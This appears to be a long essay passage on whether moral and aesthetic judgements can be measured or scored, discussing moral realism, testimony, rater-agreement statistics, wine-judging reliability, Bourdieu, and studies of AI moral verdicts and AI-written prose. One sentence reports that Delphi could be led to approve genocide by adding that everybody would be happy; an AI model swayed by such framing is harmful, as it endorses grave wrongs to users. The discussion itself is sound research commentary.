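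Hanson shows that these arguments fail to separate the two kinds of realism, but not that both must be true or both false. Someone might believe in moral facts because she is certain that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought. Few people are as certain that Venice would stay beautiful if nobody could ever enjoy it, so her reason doesn't simply carry over to beauty. Arguing from beauty to morality is more dangerous for moral realists. Someone might give up on facts about beauty because careful readers keep disagreeing, but careful people also keep disagreeing about abortion and eating meat. Unless moral disagreement has a better explanation, such as ignorance or self-interest, the same argument counts against moral facts.

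J. L. Mackie accepted that conclusion and rejected both kinds of objective value. He expected less resistance about beauty because aesthetic values are "less strongly objectified than moral ones" (quoted in Berker, *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, 2019). On the usual reading, taught in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), Mackie thought that all moral propositions were false. Berker argues that he thought only their built-in claim to objectivity was false. Berker counts 46 places where Mackie's chapter states that there are no objective values and none where it states that there are no moral values. Mackie also defended a moral theory later in the same book, which would be strange if he thought nothing was right or wrong. If Berker is right, Mackie could still say that burning the note was wrong, or that Milton was a better poet than Ogilby, as long as he did not claim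 that these values were part of the world.

In *Ethics* (1990, first published in 1977), Mackie discusses a challenge from R. M. Hare, who asked what would change if a world lost its objective values but people went on caring about the same things. Mackie answered that in the world with objective values, something "backs up and validates" some of people's concerns, and in the other world nothing does. That is a real difference, but nobody could detect it by collecting opinions. People in both worlds would give the same moral ratings, so a developer who trained a scoring system on those ratings would get the same system in either world.

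John McDowell tried to connect values to human responses without reducing values to whatever people happen to feel. He too compared values to colours, but he thought that a value, unlike a colour, is linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited" (McDowell, 2006, *Response to Dan López de Sa*). If a crowd laughs at the father's cruelty, that doesn't settle whether the cruelty was funny. McDowell also denied that endless disagreement leads to relativism, because a person can be right without being able to persuade everyone, and those who remain unpersuaded may not be to blame.

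López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, objects that McDowell's comparison can be interpreted in two ways. One supports realism without answering Mackie, and the other answers Mackie but puts realism in doubt. McDowell replies that the comparison concerns people who have the capacity to recognise value. This protects his theory from imaginary cases in which people are blind to value, but it doesn't help Ruth and Dev tell which of them has that capacity. His distinction between eliciting a response and meriting it still matters for scoring, in ethics as much as in art, because ratings record the responses an answer elicits and don't settle whether it merits them.

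### May we take somebody's word for it?

Ines can believe a friend who tells her that the chemist closes at six. If he tells her that a film is excellent, she may go to see it, but it would be odd for her to tell other people "it's excellent" before seeing it. Similarly, someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong only because her brother told her so seems to have missed something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, philosophers who object to forming aesthetic beliefs on someone else's word are called pessimists, a name that Robert Hopkins first gave in 2007 to the same position about morality.

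Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, considers two explanations of what is wrong with relying on the friend's word. The first is that it may not give Ines knowledge. Hopkins finds this hard to maintain, because if the friend's recommendations have nearly always turned out right, Ines has ordinary inductive evidence for the next one. He prefers the second, that the friend's word can give her knowledge but a further rule forbids her to use it. Experts already follow such a rule. For example, a philosopher may think a colleague's judgement is at least as good as her own and still think she ought to work out the answer for herself.

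Hopkins considers two candidates for the rule without endorsing either. Under the first, a person has a right to a moral or aesthetic belief only if she grasps what makes it true, such as the shape and colour that make a pot beautiful. The second, which applies only to aesthetics, requires her to have experienced the pot for herself. If there were principles of taste, someone who used a sound one to work out that an unseen pot was beautiful could satisfy the first rule but not the second.

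Hopkins sees where a justification of the first rule might begin in morality. On T. M. Scanlon's view, for example, morality is essentially about being able to justify our demands to one another, so a person who can't give the reasons is missing part of what morality is for. Hopkins finds the prospects less promising in aesthetics. He also has to explain why we may choose a film on a friend's advice. He answers that the rule lapses when we can neither judge for ourselves nor stay neutral, and nobody can watch every film before choosing one. The rule applies again afterwards, so if Ines sees the film and can't make up her mind, she should no longer let her friend's opinion tip the balance. Hopkins concedes that he can't argue a determined opponent out of the contrary intuition, and *My Delicate Taste* contends that no argument for pessimism defeats a plausible version of the opposing view.

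A score is a kind of testimony, usually without reasons. If a machine scores burning the note at 2 out of 10, the woman learns no reason she could give the neighbour. On Hopkins's account, she might still legitimately rely on the number if she had to decide without time to think.

### What does a mistake cost?

Moral decisions have deadlines more often than judgements about stories do. Ruth can put the plain ending in her anthology and Dev can put the ornate one in his, but the neighbour either gets his £2,000 or doesn't. People who live together need shared answers to questions like this, which helps explain why we press harder for agreement in morality. But needing to agree doesn't show that there is a correct answer, just as drivers need to agree on a side of the road even though neither side is the correct one.

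Aesthetic and moral mistakes also affect different people. A reader who follows a bad recommendation loses an evening, but if a scoring system wrongly approves of burning the note, the neighbour bears the loss without ever having consulted it. So although moral answers are easier to break down into considerations, a moral score needs to be more accurate than an aesthetic one before it is worth acting on.

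### Do ordinary people see a difference?

Most people seem to think morality is more objective than taste. In 2008, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley showed students statements about facts, morals, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. They then told the students that somebody disagreed and asked whether that person must be mistaken. The students treated moral statements as much more objective than statements of taste, and almost as objective as statements of fact.

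However, students' answers varied widely from one moral statement to another. They tended to treat it as true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, but they treated abortion and assisted dying largely as matters of opinion. In 2015, James Beebe and colleagues reported very similar patterns in China, Poland and Ecuador. How strongly people felt about an issue, and how far their society agreed on it, affected whether they saw it as a matter of fact.

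As with beauty, the results depend on how the questions are asked. When Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright offered people a wider range of answers and explained them more carefully, most of the responses denied that morality was objective. The finding that people see morality as more objective than taste is more reliable than any estimate of how many are moral realists. But it is only of limited help to anyone building a moral scorer, because people tend to treat moral questions as factual when they already agree on the answers, and a scorer is least useful for those questions.

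### Verdicts, reasoning and approval

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to produce moral verdicts by machine. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, drawn largely from crowdworkers in the United States. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong". The verdicts varied somewhat with context, so that killing a bear was classed as wrong but killing a bear to save a child was classed as acceptable. In the researchers' tests, human raters accepted about 92 per cent of the verdicts.

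That figure measures agreement with people much like those who supplied the labels. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi combined the opinions of a particular group and presented them as judgements of right and wrong. Users could also get approving verdicts on terrible things, even genocide, by adding that everybody would be happy. Delphi gave only verdicts, so a correct one about the bear didn't show that the reason the child mattered had played any part in it.

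Later researchers tried to score the reasoning. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria that experts consider important. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another and gives usable advice. Models' results on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their MoReBench scores. This approach makes good use of morality's contributory principles, because experts can agree on what an answer should consider while disagreeing about what to do. But a model can mention every consideration on the list without any of them affecting its conclusion.

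People's approval of moral advice is a separate measure. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This shows that people found the advice convincing, perhaps partly because of its tone.

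One answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model carefully discusses the debt, the inheritance and the neighbour's situation, then tells the woman she was right to burn the note. If the stored label is "wrong", the answer scores 0 on a test of verdicts. It might score 7 on a rubric of eight criteria, and readers who feel sorry for the woman might give it 9 out of 10. A developer who reports any of these scores as "moral quality" hides the choice of what to measure.

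In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on the considerations that matter. A model that has read many moral arguments might imitate competence. One way to look for the difference is to change the details of a case. If the case involves a loan from a neighbour, the model's advice should change if the neighbour had forgiven the loan, but not if he had a different name.

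Developers' published rules for their models don't supply the missing answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, adopts no single moral theory and instructs the model to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to treat the significant views on contested questions fairly, but to be clear that slavery and genocide are wrong. A scorer that followed either document could mark an answer's verdict on slavery, but on assisted dying it would have to assess how well the answer handled the disagreement.

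### Does a moral flaw make a story worse?

Suppose the ornate ending makes the father's cruelty look charming, and a developer wants a single score for it. *Aesthetic Reasons* names Hume as a philosopher who perhaps thought that a certain kind of moral flaw gives us some reason to think less of a work aesthetically. Berys Gaut later gave a general argument for this view. Works are meant to produce certain responses. A thriller is meant to frighten us, and this ending is meant to make us feel affection for the father. If his cruelty makes affection unmerited, the ending fails in one of its aims, much as a thriller does if nothing in it is frightening. Gaut thinks such a flaw always counts against a work to some extent, though its other merits may outweigh the flaw.

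Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson find an ambiguity in "unmerited". It may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, but the joke can still be funny. Similarly, it may be wrong to feel charmed by the father even though the prose is charming.

Noël Carroll makes the more modest claim that a moral flaw is also an artistic flaw when it stops morally sensitive readers from responding as the work requires. If such readers recoil from the father, the ending fails to get the response it needs. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean, who defend a form of autonomism, reply that this ending has two separate flaws. It endorses cruelty, which is a moral flaw, and it fails to charm its readers, which is an artistic one. The artistic flaw would be the same if readers had recoiled for some other reason.

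This reply works well against Carroll's argument, but less well when a story is meant to show what the father was really like. If the writer mistakes his cruelty for charm, the moral mistake is also a failure of insight, and critics count insight towards artistic merit.

A developer could avoid the dispute by scoring artistic merit $A$ and the seriousness of the moral flaw $M$ separately, and then combining them:

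$$S = A - wM$$

Suppose the ornate ending has an $A$ of 8 and an $M$ of 3, and the plain ending has an $A$ of 6 and no moral flaw. If $w$ is 1, the plain ending wins by 6 to 5. If $w$ is 0.5, the ornate ending wins by 6.5 to 6. The ratings don't determine $w$, so the developer has to choose it. Asking readers "How good is this ending?" hides the choice in their scores. Ruth may deduct points for making cruelty charming while Dev ignores it, so their scores would differ even if they agreed about both the prose and the father.

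## How far do people agree about what is good?

Two readers can give the same story ending different scores for several reasons, only some of which have to do with taste. One may be a harsh marker who gives every story a point less than other people do. The other may like ornate prose more than most readers. Either may have been tired. To find out how far people agree, researchers have to separate these causes.

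### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose that many readers rate many endings, and then rate them all again a week later. Each rating is a sum of parts:

$$X_{ijk} = \mu + o_i + r_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $X_{ijk}$ is the rating that reader $j$ gives ending $i$ on occasion $k$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the ratings. $o_i$ is how far above or below that average readers in general place the ending, and $r_j$ is how generous the reader is. $p_{ij}$ is this reader's liking for this ending beyond what the ending's popularity and the reader's generosity would predict. The rest, $e_{ijk}$, is error. If Dev gives the ornate ending two points more than expected in both weeks, those two points are part of $p_{ij}$. If he gives it 7 one week and 5 the next, the change is error.

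The variance of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread, splits into the same four parts. The variance of $o$ reflects shared taste, and the variance of $p$ reflects private taste. The second week of ratings is needed to distinguish lasting preferences from passing moods.

For example, let the variance be 2 for the endings, 2 for the readers' particular likings and 1 for error, and remove the differences in generosity by subtracting each reader's own average. Shared and private taste are then equally strong. The reliability of one rating, which is also the correlation between two readers, is the shared part divided by the total. Averaging over 20 readers leaves the shared part as it was and divides everything else by 20:

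$$\frac{2}{2+2+1} = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{2+\frac{2+1}{20}} = \frac{2}{2.15} \approx 0.93$$

The average ratings of 20 readers are precise, because those of another 20 would correlate with them at 0.93. But they predict an individual's ratings poorly, correlating with a new reader's at only 0.61 and so accounting for about 37 per cent of the variance. Adding a million more readers would raise that correlation only to 0.63, whereas the new reader's own ratings from the week before would correlate at 0.80.

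Agreement looks even weaker when the same numbers are converted into choices between two endings. If tastes follow a bell curve, two readers with these settled preferences would choose the same one of two randomly picked endings two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. All 20 readers would agree on fewer than one pair in ten. So if one work is better than another only when every qualified judge prefers it, about nine pairs in ten would have no ranking, unless qualified judges agree more than these readers do.

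### Faces

Psychologists who study facial attractiveness used to report that people largely agree about it. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread their statistics. They had relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the judges' average rating. With enough judges, that average can be reliable even if individual judges agree very little. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. A low correlation between two judges can also reflect inconsistency in each judge's ratings rather than private taste. If judges' ratings correlate at 0.40 with each other's and also at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings, everything stable in their judgements is shared.

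Hönekopp therefore had people in Germany rate photographs of faces from 1 to 7, and rate them again a week later. The table gives the correlation between two judges' ratings in the first week, the correlation between a judge's first and second ratings, and the share of the stable variance that comes from private taste. Judges who give higher ratings overall may like the faces more or may just use higher numbers, so Hönekopp calculated that share both excluding and including these differences between judges.

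| Experiment | Faces | Judges | Two judges | Same judge, a week later | Private share, generosity left out | Private share, generosity counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 31 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 49% | 57% |
| 2 | 60 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 56% | 65% |
| 3 | 54 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 44% | 57% |

The worked example is therefore close to what happens with real faces. The average ratings had reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.99, yet in the second experiment one judge ranked the most popular face 30th out of 60. Judges who give higher ratings also seem to do so partly because they like the faces more. In the third experiment, judges with higher average ratings tended to look at the faces for longer, though the correlations were weak.

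These percentages depend on which faces the judges see. The private share rose to 84 per cent when Hönekopp kept only the middle half of the faces by average attractiveness, and fell to 35 per cent when he kept only the top and bottom quarters. The amount of private taste barely changed, so the shifts came from how much the faces differed in general appeal. This helps explain Hume's observation about works of similar merit. A researcher who compares Milton with Ogilby will find far more agreement than one who compares two good poets.

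For comparison, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces, a judgement with a factual answer. The correlation was 0.79 between raters and 0.87 between a rater's first and second answers. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that raters shared about nine tenths of what was stable in their judgements. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, which gives about six tenths. The share for attractiveness, about half, is lower than both.

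For photographs of other things too, average ratings are reliable even though individuals differ. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of a standard set of images had a reliability of 0.976, while two participants' ratings correlated at 0.40 on average. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* used computer-vision models to predict individuals' beauty ratings of images from the same set. The predictions correlated with a person's ratings at 0.43 on average, but for the least predictable person the correlation was slightly negative.

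### Landscapes, buildings and art

People agree less about things that people have made than about natural things. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) showed different groups of participants images of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors or artworks. Preferences for faces and landscapes were largely shared, while preferences for the other three varied much more from person to person. In a second experiment, the same people judged landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes. Each person's own judgments were just as consistent for the buildings as for the landscapes, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

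Participants also had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, which showed how much effort they would make to keep looking at it. The result was the same, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). The institute adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. This goes too far, because low agreement means only that one person's ranking hardly predicts another's. The researchers conjecture that people agree more about faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life.

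Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's method to measure the contrast between art and faces. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste made up 75 per cent of their taste in the artworks and 40 per cent of their taste in the faces. The researchers also told half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge as other people would. This changed the ratings of the faces more than the ratings of the artworks, perhaps because the women had no clear idea what other people like in abstract art.

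*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) supports the contrast with a much larger sample of more than a thousand Australian twins. Stable differences between individuals, including how generously they rated, accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44 per cent for faces and 35 per cent for scenes. For voices, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that preferences were highly individual by every measure of agreement it used.

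Recent work is consistent with this picture and adds detail. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed ratings of 11,723 artworks by 555 people, with a median of 479 works per person. It could not attribute 62 per cent of the variance to the works or to how high each person's ratings were overall. For a collection of photographs, the figure was 46 per cent. These figures include error as well as private taste, so they are upper limits on private taste. But some of the private taste in art was very consistent. People's preferences for abstract over figurative art in one half of the artworks correlated at 0.96 with their preferences in the other half. Private taste may therefore be partly a general preference that extends to works a person hasn't yet seen.

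*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* places more emphasis on what people share. It used visual features that a computer can calculate to predict how beautiful two films seemed to viewers from moment to moment. A model trained on some viewers also worked for others, though less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for the other film, *Home*.

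The choice of pictures may bias many of these results. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) found that most existing collections of rated images contain far too many beautiful ones. If Hönekopp's result for faces also holds for pictures, leaving out the ugly ones would make taste look more private than it is.

Most of these experiments also measured what people like, or find attractive or beautiful. Such an experiment would record which ending Ines enjoys more, but not which one she thinks is better written. People could agree more about how good something is than about how much they enjoy it. Stories are made by people, as paintings are and faces aren't, so private taste in fiction may well be strong, but we can't establish that from ratings of pictures.

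### Where private taste comes from

To separate the influence of genes from that of experience, researchers compare identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with non-identical twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar tastes, genes probably influence taste. Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*. According to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences*, 547 identical pairs and 214 same-sex non-identical pairs rated 200 faces. Bignardi and colleagues put the genetic share of the differences in preference at 22 per cent, and the New Statesman (2015) reported that experiences unique to each twin accounted for the other 78 per cent.

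Bignardi and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected to the measure behind those percentages. That measure came close to measuring how typical a person's taste is, meaning how well their ratings follow everyone else's average. But two people can be equally untypical and still disagree. If Ruth likes spare prose and Dev likes ornate prose, their ratings may be equally far from the average, and a twin study of typicality would then count them as alike.

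The reanalysis also compared the members of each pair directly. Across faces, scenes and abstract images, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64, those of non-identical twins at 0.60, and those of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age at 0.54. Genes therefore seem to have only a small effect on which images a person prefers. They matter more for typicality, explaining about a third of the variation for faces and for scenes, but none for abstract images, where the twins' shared environment explained 29 per cent.

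The original conclusion about faces largely holds, but "environment" is a loose word for the variation unique to each twin. In this kind of analysis, that variation includes measurement error as well as the effects of everything that happened to only one twin. The analysis also doesn't separate experiences that taught someone to see more in a picture from those that only made it familiar.

### Agreement across cultures

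Claims about universal beauty usually concern averages. In surveys by the artists Komar and Melamid, people in very different countries preferred landscapes with trees, open areas and water, and liked the colour blue. The philosopher Denis Dutton, whose argument *Landscape and Health* discusses, inferred that these preferences were innate. Arthur Danto suspected that people had learned them from calendars, which look much the same everywhere. Even if Dutton was right, people who all like water in a landscape may still rank particular landscapes very differently.

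Findings about faces also show broad preferences, but not how far two people would agree about a particular woman. *An exploratory, cross-cultural study on perception of putative cyclical changes* notes that virtually every culture studied values femininity in women's faces, though some much more than others. PsyPost's *The gender attractiveness gap* describes a pooled analysis of 52 studies, with about 28,500 people and data from 76 countries, in which both men and women rated female faces higher than male ones.

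The judges in Hönekopp's second experiment were Asian, Black and white. None of the Asian or Black judges had been born in Germany, where they had lived for two years on average. Judges rated faces of their own race slightly higher, at an average of 3.5 against 3.3 for other faces. But the share due to private taste was only seven points higher than in the first experiment, where everyone was white. Most of the disagreement was evidently between individuals rather than between racial groups, at least among people living in one German city.

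Western listeners find consonant chords pleasant and dissonant ones unpleasant. This preference depends on culture, though many theorists had thought it universal. In 2016, Josh McDermott and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music, found both kinds of chord equally pleasant. The Tsimane' had no trouble hearing the chords, and they shared the Western dislike of acoustically rough sounds. A panel of Western listeners would have agreed about the chords and might have mistaken their own culture's preference for a universal one.

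### The music market

People also agree because they copy one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website built to measure this, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers. Visitors who listened to a song rated it from one to five stars and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and each world's counts developed independently.

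In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally among the songs in each of the eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of those visitors. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. A later version with 2,930 participants, who differed considerably from the first group in background and taste, gave similar results.

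The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors, who chose without seeing the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. This measure reflects only a song's appeal to those particular visitors, and a critic could think they were wrong about all 48 songs.

A website that sorts stories by upvotes works much like the second experiment. Early votes move a story up the page, where more people read it and vote for it. A very high count is some evidence that a story isn't among the worst, but small differences between popular stories may reflect little more than who voted first. Sales are even harder to interpret, because marketing and reviews add to the influence of other buyers. A better way to find out what readers like is to hide the counts, shuffle the order and collect ratings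 before readers have seen each other's.

The statistics also become misleading if readers don't judge independently. Readers who copy each other increase the variance between works, which a researcher would mistake for shared taste. Dividing the readers' differences by 20 is also valid only if the 20 readers judged independently. If most of them followed the first few, their average contains much less information than 20 separate opinions would.

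The experiment also raises a doubt about the test of time, on which Windsor's defence of Hume relies. Nobody can rerun the history of literature to see whether Homer would be ranked highest again. Lasting acclaim is probably better evidence than a week of downloads, because a fashion would have to survive many changes of audience to win it. But it may be better at excluding poor works than at ranking good ones.

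### What agreement would prove

Even complete and independent agreement would not show that a judgement was correct. Nearly everybody sees the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, because human visual systems are alike, but measuring the lines shows that they are equal. A universal liking for sunsets could likewise come from shared biology. On a response-dependent view, where beauty depends on how people respond, that liking would still be good evidence that sunsets are beautiful if the people who share it are suitable judges. If beauty is mind-independent, the liking is evidence only if the best explanation for it is that people have detected the beauty.

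A correct view can also be rare. Suppose the second page of the story mentions that the father nailed up the letterbox years ago. Nineteen readers forget this and give the plain ending a high mark. The twentieth remembers it and gives the ending a low mark, because the woman can't have pushed the key through. If this reader showed the others the page, most of them would probably lower their marks. Until then, the variance calculation treats the low mark as private taste, and asking more readers who forget the letterbox would make the average more precise without correcting it.

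## Do trained judges see something that ordinary readers miss?

The reader who remembered the nailed-up letterbox noticed a fault that nineteen others missed, and she could prove it by turning back a page. Trained judges claim to notice faults that are harder to point to, such as a false note in a sentence or a lifeless patch in a painting. Hume defined his true judges as having this ability, but whether real critics have it is an empirical question.

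Suppose Ruth teaches creative writing, and her colleagues agree with her that the ornate ending is overwritten. They may all have noticed a real fault, such as the dog distracting from the woman just as she leaves. They may have learned the same convention, since many writing courses teach students to distrust ornament. Teachers in another century might have learned the opposite. Or they may dislike ornate prose because disliking it marks them as well-read.

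These explanations predict different things. If Ruth perceives a fault, she should find it again when she rereads the ending without recognising it, and other readers should often see it once she points it out. If she is following a convention, she may be just as consistent, but equally experienced critics with different training would disagree with her. If status explains her verdict, a famous name on the title page should change it. All three explanations may apply to the same critic at once.

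### Agreement without criteria

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile described the consensual assessment technique, which researchers still use widely to measure creativity. Participants all make the same kind of thing from the same materials, such as a collage from one set of paper shapes. People who know the field then rate the results. They work alone, see the pieces in different random orders and compare them with one another instead of with an ideal. Amabile gave her judges no definition of creativity and no criteria. She also asked them to rate technical skill and other qualities, to check that they weren't just rating neat work as creative.

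Panels that work this way often reach a reliability of about 0.8. As with faces, this is the reliability of the panel's average rating, and any two judges may agree far less.

Even without a rubric, judges may agree because they had similar teachers. Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is, so her technique could never reveal that all of them were wrong. Somebody also has to decide which observers are appropriate, and Hume's critics raised much the same difficulty about his true judges.

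The choice between expert and novice judges seems to matter more for poetry than for short stories. In 2008 James Kaufman and colleagues had ten experts and 106 students rate the creativity of 205 short poems, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.2. When they repeated the comparison with short stories a year later, the correlation was about 0.7. The poetry experts therefore responded to something that the students mostly didn't, but we can't tell from the correlations alone whether the experts perceived more or just followed a different convention.

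### The same wine three times

A simple way to test judges is to give them the same thing more than once without telling them. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes such a test, run from 2005 to 2008 with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines at a time, three of them poured from the same bottle. Only about 10 per cent of the judges kept all three within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked.

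A judge who gives the same wine both a bronze and a gold can't be reporting a stable perception of its quality, or even applying a convention reliably. The judges worked in hard conditions, though. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), they could face 150 or more wines in a day, and the organisers planned to cut that to as few as 75 to reduce fatigue. The organisers also planned to use Hodgson's data to drop judges who failed the test year after year. Using several years of results is sensible because a judge who has to match only three glasses will sometimes succeed by luck.

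The test checks only reliability, since a judge who always rewards sweetness could pass. But it is easy to run and can identify judges whose single verdicts nobody should rely on. A literary prize could run a version by asking its readers to mark a few stories again some months later. Stories are more memorable than wine, so the gap would need to be long enough for the readers to forget their marks.

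### Looking at Kinkade again

Critics may prefer great paintings simply because they have seen them so often. Repeated contact with something tends to make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 2003 James Cutting briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards these students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen them before. Cutting concluded that exposure does much to explain which works enter the canon. If he is right, the critics' favourites are in the canon partly because museums and textbooks kept showing them.

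However, the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* points out that all of Cutting's paintings were good ones. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that added bad ones. The researchers repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold in huge numbers and appalled critics. With repeated viewing, people liked Kinkade's paintings less, but their liking for Millais's did not fall.

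This result counts against the idea that familiarity alone produces taste. It also suggests that ordinary people can learn, without instruction, to notice some of what critics object to if they look long enough. Nobody told the participants to look down on Kinkade, so the result favours perception over status as an explanation of taste.

The experiment still compares only two painters. Kinkade's pictures may be more alike than Millais's, or so sweet that people tire of them, as they tire of a catchy song they were right to enjoy at first. Meskin and colleagues nevertheless propose, as a rough test of quality, that repeated viewing makes people like bad art less and other art more. They considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as the bad pictures in a follow-up, but left them out because the work grew on them, reasoning that they would have come to like it less if it were bad. But an experiment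 can't test that rule if the researchers also use it to choose the bad paintings. They would need critics to choose the paintings beforehand, and would then have to keep all of them.

### Taste as a mark of class

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known argument that expert taste is a matter of status. He analysed surveys of more than a thousand people in France in the 1960s and found that their preferences followed their education and their family's social position. Teachers in higher education favoured Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers favoured *The Blue Danube*. When interviewers showed people a photograph of an old woman's hands, workers tended to talk about how much she must have suffered, while the highly educated compared the picture to paintings and novels.

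Bourdieu argued that children in educated families learn early to pay attention to a work's form rather than what it depicts. Schools and employers then reward this habit as though it were natural talent. He called such advantages cultural capital, because families can pass them on and turn them into jobs and influence. He also argued that people use taste to set themselves apart from those of lower social status, so Ruth might dislike ornate prose partly because less educated readers admire it.

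An obvious reply is that a judgement can be correct wherever it comes from. Ruth may have learned arithmetic at an expensive school too, and that doesn't make her sums wrong. If a privileged education taught her to notice when a simile fails, the fault is still real even though other people never had the chance to learn to see it, which would be a reason to teach more people.

A better argument for Bourdieu is that if Ruth's upbringing would have led her to condemn any ornate ending, good or bad, her verdict is no evidence of whether this one is good. To find out whether her verdicts depend on the work or only on its social associations, we could give her several ornate passages, some with mixed metaphors and some without, and see whether she distinguishes them. Bourdieu's surveys were not designed to test this. People chose their favourite music from a list of titles, so a preference for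 Bach could reflect his reputation as easily as his music.

The tastes associated with high status also change. In 1996 the sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern found that high-status Americans had come to like many kinds of popular music as well as classical. If expert judgement were only snobbery, critics would have had little reason to keep distinguishing good popular songs from bad ones once popular music had become acceptable among high-status people.

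### Twenty-eight writers and 516 other readers

A more direct test is to give trained and untrained readers the same anonymous passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did this with prose by people and by language models. The human passages came from 28 writers recruited from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest degree in creative writing. Each passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Their instructions contained 20 extracts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content to write.

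Three models received the same instructions: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers paired each of 150 human passages with one from a model. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete books except for the passage whose content it would have to reproduce. Each of these 30 models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human imitations of the same author.

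The 28 writers were the trained readers, but none judged their own work. The other readers were 516 native English speakers with college degrees. No reader knew where a passage came from. Three trained readers and about 20 others read each pair, chose the better-written passage and explained why. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The table gives the estimated percentage who chose the AI passage over the human one.

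| AI text | Quality, trained readers | Quality, lay readers | Style, trained readers | Style, lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 19.3 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 43.3 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 19.3 | 50.3 | 16.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author | 57.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 80.3 |

Before fine-tuning, trained readers preferred GPT-4o's prose to that of professional-level writers 19.3 per cent of the time, while lay readers preferred it 62.1 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning raised these shares to 57.8 and 69.9 per cent. The rise among trained readers would be smaller if measured from Claude's 43.3 per cent, which was statistically compatible with an even split.

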